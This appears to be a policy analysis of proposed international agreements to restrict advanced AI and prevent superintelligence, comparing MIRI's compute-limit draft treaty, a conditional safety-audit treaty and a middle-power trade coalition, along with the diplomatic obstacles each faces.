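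A core group might grow out of a call by Norway and Finland for control over the most advanced models, which 32 states and the European Commission have signed. That is not far short of the 46 states that began the cluster munitions process, but those states had promised to finish a treaty by a fixed date. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed a separate call, French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Security.

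Many possible sponsors also have ties to one of the two leading powers. Brazil helped steer both the nuclear ban and the push for rules on autonomous weapons, and is now a founding member of WAICO. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain pact, in June 2026. They could still sponsor a treaty, but these ties give Beijing and Washington ways to discourage them.

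A forum is the easiest of the four to obtain. Two-thirds of the states voting for or against a resolution in the General Assembly could open negotiations, as they did on nuclear weapons in 2016, without involving either of the new AI bodies. But a sponsor would first have to write the resolution and state what the negotiations would cover.

### Red lines without the leading AI states

Critics say that red lines mean little if the United States and China reject them. The organisers reply that "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society" can produce binding treaties without the largest military powers, as they did with the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons. They also argue that even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders, and cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological weapons ban, both agreed during the Cold War.

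The first reply shows that such a treaty can exist, which few people doubt, but not that it would restrain anyone outside it. The nuclear ban is also a poor example. The two Cold War treaties are better evidence that rivals can agree, but Washington and Moscow settled the core of both themselves. So these treaties support approaching the United States and China directly at least as much as they support a coalition.

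The organisers could make a stronger argument from trade. Almost every country buys AI, whereas countries without nuclear weapons are not customers for them. Macron wants companies to accept his principles as a condition of access to markets. Mottley wants the right to switch off any AI system Barbados buys, and wants AI companies to pay if their agents hack a Barbadian bank. Barbados is too small to impose such terms on its own, but the EU already bans some uses of AI within its borders. A treaty could extend such conditions to many markets, and American and Chinese companies would have to meet them or lose sales there.

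Buyers have leverage only if they are willing to go without the product. Many members of Pax Silica want assurances that they will keep their access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues, and a government that fears losing a product cannot easily threaten to refuse it. Market rules also suit only some of the red lines. They could stop a chatbot from posing as a person or manipulating a child, because those harms happen where the company sells its service. But a company that builds a dangerous model and keeps it in its own data centre has no foreign sales of that model to lose.

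## Proposed agreements to prevent superintelligence

Several researchers and NGOs have drafted agreements to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Two detailed plans propose much the same limits but differ on who should start. One begins with the United States and China, which would run the agreement together, and the other with middle powers, which would use trade to push both superpowers into joining. Governments are not negotiating either plan.

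Both plans assume that winning the AI race might not help the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a country that races: its rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, or humans may lose control of the AI they have built. The first two are familiar from older arms races. Losing control of AI would hurt the winner as much as the loser, so a government that takes this danger seriously has a reason to want limits even when it is ahead.

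### A draft led by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its governance team published a model treaty of fifteen articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text and a commentary on each article.

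The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. The limit is set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
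| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would apply to training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one above the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because no one can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider overshooting much worse than stopping early.

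Inspectors would monitor chips to catch prohibited runs. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or their equivalent, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The time that clusters of different sizes would need to reach the two limits shows why the threshold is so low.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
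|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Governments would have 120 days to find and declare all their clusters. They would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data and whistleblowers to find unreported chips. A thousand hidden chips could reach the upper limit in 12 days, and they would be a tiny share of the smuggled computing power Epoch AI thinks was in China by the end of 2025. But a violation of this size would not produce a leading model. Developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

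Small violations would become more serious if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 chips could supply in nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many sites.

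The research ban is the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers, and they expect this to work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That figure leaves out AI systems, whose copies inspectors cannot count the way they can count scientists. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering.

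Inspectors would also learn much about their rivals, because they would read all of a run's code and training data before approving it, though they could not take copies. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that governments would resist giving them this access. The permitted runs would be small and use only methods on an approved list, so their code should contain few valuable secrets. But the declared facilities might also run military or intelligence software, and neither government would want the other's inspectors near it.

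### Two vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could add others. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto a decision of the technical body that runs inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

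Two members can reach consensus much more easily than the 128 parties to the CCW. Requiring consensus also means that neither superpower has to fear being outvoted, which was the Soviet objection in 1946. But because the council approves challenge inspections, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, as the article on the council's powers is written. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected state cannot do this alone. MIRI's draft compensates by letting both powers keep spying on each other, and either could treat a refused inspection as a reason to act.

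Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them, and its amendments would bind every member. This goes further than the inequality India objected to in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the two leading states could also change the rules without the other members' consent.

Taiwan's chip factories need a separate arrangement because China would not accept Taiwan as a party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already allows nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar agreement might work for chips.

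The most contentious article authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, whether or not they have joined the agreement. Sanctions and visa bans come first. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Outsiders would not have consented to this, so the article relies on the right of self-defence to justify attacking them. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. But attacks on Iranian sites also helped to cause the failure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026, so force may delay a programme but can also damage the treaty it is meant to protect.

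### How two rivals might get there

Scher and colleagues say that neither government wanted such an agreement in 2025. They describe a way to reach one in stages but call it "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

1. The two presidents declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes and will not be the first to use it in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and the like. Each country starts tracking its own chips.
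2. Officials set up secure channels. Each year the two governments tell each other in confidence what their most important AI systems can do and where their data centres are, and they give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work on controlling superintelligence, and governments prepare for its effects on jobs and security.
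6. The world builds it, with safeguards in place.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. Most of the first stage is missing, since neither government has begun the yearly disclosures or promised not to start AI cyberattacks on the other's infrastructure. Still, the two governments have made some progress without being persuaded that superintelligence would kill anyone, which suggests that the early stages do not depend on accepting MIRI's view of the danger, though the third stage probably does.

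MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals might go further. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. These allies did not have to trust each other, because each feared the common enemy more. The essay concedes that superintelligence is not an external enemy and that the threat is not yet clear to everyone. A treaty against superintelligence would also have to come before any attack, whereas Britain and the Soviet Union joined forces after Germany had bombed one and invaded the other.

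Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into doing so. If they are right, the larger obstacle to an agreement is the United States, which would have to give up its lead. MIRI's draft acknowledges that loss as a drawback.

### A treaty with a condition

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier plans and proposes a milder "conditional AI safety treaty" that also starts with the two superpowers. Training above a set size would trigger an audit rather than a ban, and development would stop only if the auditors found an unacceptable risk.

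The auditors would come from a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that already test models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. They would examine a model several times during its development, with access to its inner workings. If an institute was not convinced that the model was safe enough, the government concerned would have to pause the project. Private firms could audit a developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military AI. Some other proposals would allow an international laboratory to work above the limit, but this treaty makes no such exception.

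An article in the South China Morning Post proposes that Xi and Trump sign a treaty first and predicts that the rest of the world will follow. The treaty would restrict nobody until a model comes close to being dangerous. This condition is meant to let people sign even if they disagree about timing, whether they expect human-level AI within two or three years or in ten. A government that thinks the fears are exaggerated can also sign, because it expects the limit never to apply.

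This makes the conditional treaty easier to sign than MIRI's, but countries could then dispute the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Depending on how strict an institute is, it might therefore pause every large project or none. Each institute may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on its own country's models, so Beijing would have to trust an American institute's verdict on American models, and Washington would have to trust a Chinese institute's verdict on Chinese models. MIRI's draft avoids this by putting inspectors from both countries at every monitored site.

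Scher and colleagues make a more basic objection, that nobody can reliably foresee when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as those who train it. The conditional treaty's tests during training would help only if the ability became apparent before it did harm. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal to make tests more persuasive by starting from the evidence that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

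The two proposals are closer on where oversight should begin, because both base the threshold on the amount of computation. But the plans that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their first thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Negotiators would have to agree on a threshold and then keep lowering it as training methods improved.

### Would holdouts race ahead?

A common objection to any halt is that countries outside it will keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

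MIRI replies that holdouts would lack the hardware. China, the United States and their close allies together control the chip supply chain, so if they all joined, holdouts could not buy new chips, and their existing ones would wear out. Members could also refuse to import AI services from holdouts, and could arrest researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work. Countries that joined would get access to the members' computing centres for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost.

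This is a good answer for a holdout such as North Korea. MIRI accepts that better algorithms developed outside the agreement could eventually make up for a shortage of chips, but thinks this would take a poorly equipped country many years. The answer works only if both superpowers join, so a coalition that starts without them needs a different one. If China stayed out, it would have its own chip industry, and if the United States stayed out, it would have most of the world's AI computing power.

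### When the parties may leave

An agreement to stop building something is hard to sign if nobody knows when it will end. Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled. Their terms for ending obligations mostly cover states that want to leave early. This is a serious gap for AI, because governments would be giving up large economic benefits and would want to know what would allow them to regain those benefits.

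Conditions for lifting the limits are difficult to write, and Finke finds a weakness in each of several candidates. If the limits lasted for a fixed term, companies could spend it preparing to race on the day it expired. A council of experts could judge when AI is safe, but governments might not accept its view of which dangers matter. A period without AI accidents would be easy to check, but it would prove little about stronger systems, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Finke therefore proposes that the limits start at once while a new organisation spends five years working out the conditions for relaxing them.

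| | MIRI's draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Who decides when to relax the limits | The council, by consensus | The parties, on the new organisation's advice |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties of a state that leaves | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | None proposed |

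Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay until the United States and China both agree to loosen them, so either can keep them in place, whereas Finke's agreement expires unless the parties settle on conditions or vote to extend it, so either can let it lapse. New START lapsed in much this way. A cautious government should prefer MIRI's rule, but one that doubts the danger might accept only Finke's.

The notice periods also protect against different dangers. Finke's is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members should be free to respond within that time. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. MIRI's draft focuses more on the departing member, which could start a race as soon as it was no longer bound. The twelve-month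 notice period gives the other members time to make sure its chips are removed.

The United States seems very unlikely to hand over its data centres if it decides to leave a treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as switches that let each superpower permanently shut off the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A state that left would then lose its computing power at once. But a government would need to be very frightened of superintelligence to give its main rival such a switch.

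### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

The second plan has the middle powers move first. Its designers think these countries are in a poor position if the race continues, because they can't build superintelligence themselves and can't order anyone else to stop. Their usual choice is to side with a superpower and hope it respects their independence after it wins, which the designers call the "Vassal's Wager". This strategy gives them no protection if the winner loses control of its AI.

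The plan would not replace MIRI's limits on chips, training and research. It is a way to bring countries into such a system when few have joined, and it has four main parts:

- Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.
- They agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on the penalty for crossing each one, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation.
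- They impose each penalty together, so that a superpower cannot easily single out one of them for revenge.
- In extreme cases they may treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement takes effect once its signatories account for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, they have no obligations under it and need not provoke anyone. This threshold improves on the usual rule in campaign treaties, which counts how many states have joined, regardless of size.

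The output test looks easier to meet than the population test. Alliance of Democracies' *An Alliance of Middle-Power Democracies Led by a D7*, a proposal by the former NATO chief Anders Fogh Rasmussen, would unite Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It was not designed for this purpose. Its members together produce about 30 per cent of world output but have only about 9 per cent of the world's population. India alone could make up the population shortfall. Without India or China, the coalition would need several countries as large as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, but the governments of many such countries have been asking the UN for more AI.

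### A tipping point in numbers

Under the plan, membership is expected to spread because exclusion hurts more as the coalition grows. A state will join once the harm from being shut out exceeds what it gains by staying out.

Suppose exclusion costs a state 0.2 per cent of its income for every 1 per cent of the world economy inside the coalition. The founders account for 20 per cent of the world economy, so exclusion at first costs a state 4 per cent of its income. The remaining states gain different percentages of their income from staying out.

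| State or group | Share of world economy | Gain from staying out | Cost of exclusion when it decides | Members' share after it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 20% | – | – | 20% |
| A | 15% | 3 | 4 | 35% |
| B | 15% | 6 | 7 | 50% |
| C, a superpower | 20% | 9 | 10 | 70% |
| D, the leading superpower | 30% | 13 | 14 | 100% |

Everyone joins, though the founders alone could not have persuaded C or D. At the start, D would gain 13 by staying out and lose only 4. Each new member makes it easier for the next to join, and D joins only after its rival does. If the founders had only 14 per cent of the world economy, A would lose 2.8 by staying out but gain 3, so nobody would join.

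The chain breaks if D believes it is close to superintelligence and values staying out at 25. D would lose only 14 even if everyone else isolated it completely, so it never joins. C would then have stopped its own work while its rival continued, and would probably leave again. The designers recognise this and say the plan depends on starting early, before either superpower thinks it is close to winning.

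The other change costs D less. D threatens A with a loss of 2 per cent of its income if it joins. Staying out would now cost A 4 per cent of its income, while joining would cost it 5 per cent, made up of the 3 per cent gain it would give up and the 2 per cent punishment. A therefore stays out, and the coalition never grows large enough for B and C to join, so D stops the whole process by threatening one country. The founders could restart it by paying A a little more than 1 per cent of its income, if they were willing to do the same each time D threatened another country.

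### Chips against American pressure

The size of a country's economy is a poor measure of its power over AI. If chip suppliers such as the Netherlands and Taiwan joined, exclusion would harm an AI superpower much more than in the example. This is the best argument for the plan, and no similar argument applied to the earlier campaign treaties.

A chip embargo would put pressure on the United States slowly, because the country would keep the processors it already has and Taiwan's main chip-maker has begun production there. It would also hurt China less than it would hurt the United States, since China has already lost access to many of the best foreign chips and has had to develop its own. The United States could reasonably complain that a coalition meant to restrain both superpowers was in practice helping China.

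Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks middle powers should use the same leverage to demand guaranteed access to American AI in return for helping the United States beat China. To make the demand credible, they should be ready to sell chips and equipment to China instead. Forethought thinks they could also demand a pause, but that Washington might refuse because pausing would mean giving up a great deal if the danger of losing control is low.

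Forethought's bargain is a serious competitor to the coalition plan. It is easier for a government to accept because it promises more AI rather than less, and a country that has secured access to American models has something to lose by joining a group that wants to halt them. But the bargain does little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and it could speed up the race by helping one side.

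The most serious objection to the coalition is that the United States could punish members individually. A critic of the plan argues that even if members promise to share the burden of retaliation, Washington can still offer one of them a private deal or threaten it alone. One of the designers agreed and said the first version had not dealt with the problem. The designer suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, and added that leaders would need to believe deeply in the danger, because a government with weaker reasons could be bought off.

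The evidence favours the critic, since nearly all NATO members stayed away from the 2017 nuclear ban talks because the United States asked them to. Heavy penalties for defectors might also discourage countries from joining. The right of self-defence doesn't help much either, because Britain and France are the only likely founders with nuclear weapons, and neither could plausibly threaten a data centre in Texas. The designer thought military deterrence had a good chance of working if middle powers took it more seriously, but did not say how.

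### What Canada could do

Policy advisers and AI experts met at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026 under a rule that let reporters quote speakers but not name them. One adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser was arguing for a coalition of middle powers, because Canada lacked the leverage to make such a call alone.

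Another speaker, who had recently visited California, said that people working on the most advanced models were very worried about the pace. They reportedly did not trust their own government to act in good faith and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". Sympathetic staff could help a coalition by providing information, as whistleblowers would under MIRI's draft, but they could not stop Washington from punishing the coalition.

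Carney appeared willing to let the United States go first on AI, though Canada had not waited for it on landmines. In a speech at Davos that year, he had called on middle powers to work together, but one adviser in Ottawa saw little follow-up. In the same week as the meeting, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked the G7 summit for a coalition led by the United States. According to BetaKit, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

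### An NGO that changed its mind

One small NGO has tried both routes. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and technology entrepreneur, first promoted a treaty that anyone could start. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (2024) criticised AI diplomacy for relying on vetoes and loosely organised summits. It proposed an open coalition of NGOs and states that would call an assembly to write a treaty. The model was the United States constitution, which grew out of a meeting that two states convened.

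A fact sheet for the same project, *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, proposed assembling a "critical mass" of NGOs and states first and bringing in both AI superpowers jointly. In July 2024 the project began working through a new body, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the Baruch Plan of 1946. According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, it would unite NGOs from around the world "and then states". The coalition grew from six NGOs to ten, mostly through the work of volunteers.

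By 2026 the coalition was trying to persuade Trump to lead a treaty together with Xi. Guerreschi describes a campaign aimed at about a dozen people who might convince him, among them Vice-President JD Vance, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The coalition compiled a memo of more than 350 pages on what these people believe and how to approach them. It made a first tour of the United States in October 2025 and planned a visit to Washington in February 2026.

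Guerreschi explains the change by arguing that even a perfect treaty with 100 signatures would not matter if the United States and China stayed out, and that neither Xi nor Trump was likely to accept one that others led. Since Xi had repeatedly called for international rules on AI, Guerreschi concluded that Trump was the one who needed persuading. There was also little time, and the two presidents expected to meet four times in 2026. The coalition's experience may have been another reason for the change. Its 2026 account lists ten NGOs and more than forty advisers, but no governments.

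The new approach fits the distribution of power better, and Guerreschi puts the coalition's total funding at only $60,000. But it depends on a chain of guesses about the private views of a few people. It also assumes Xi's support, although calling for global governance does not mean agreeing to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres. Guerreschi cites polls in which 77 per cent of American voters support a strong international treaty on AI, but the experiments on the nuclear ban suggest that such support could shrink quickly once the government argued against the treaty.

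By late November 2026, Trump's talks with Xi had produced no limit on AI. If the campaign changed Trump's mind, he would still need Senate approval for a treaty, and his term ends in January 2029.
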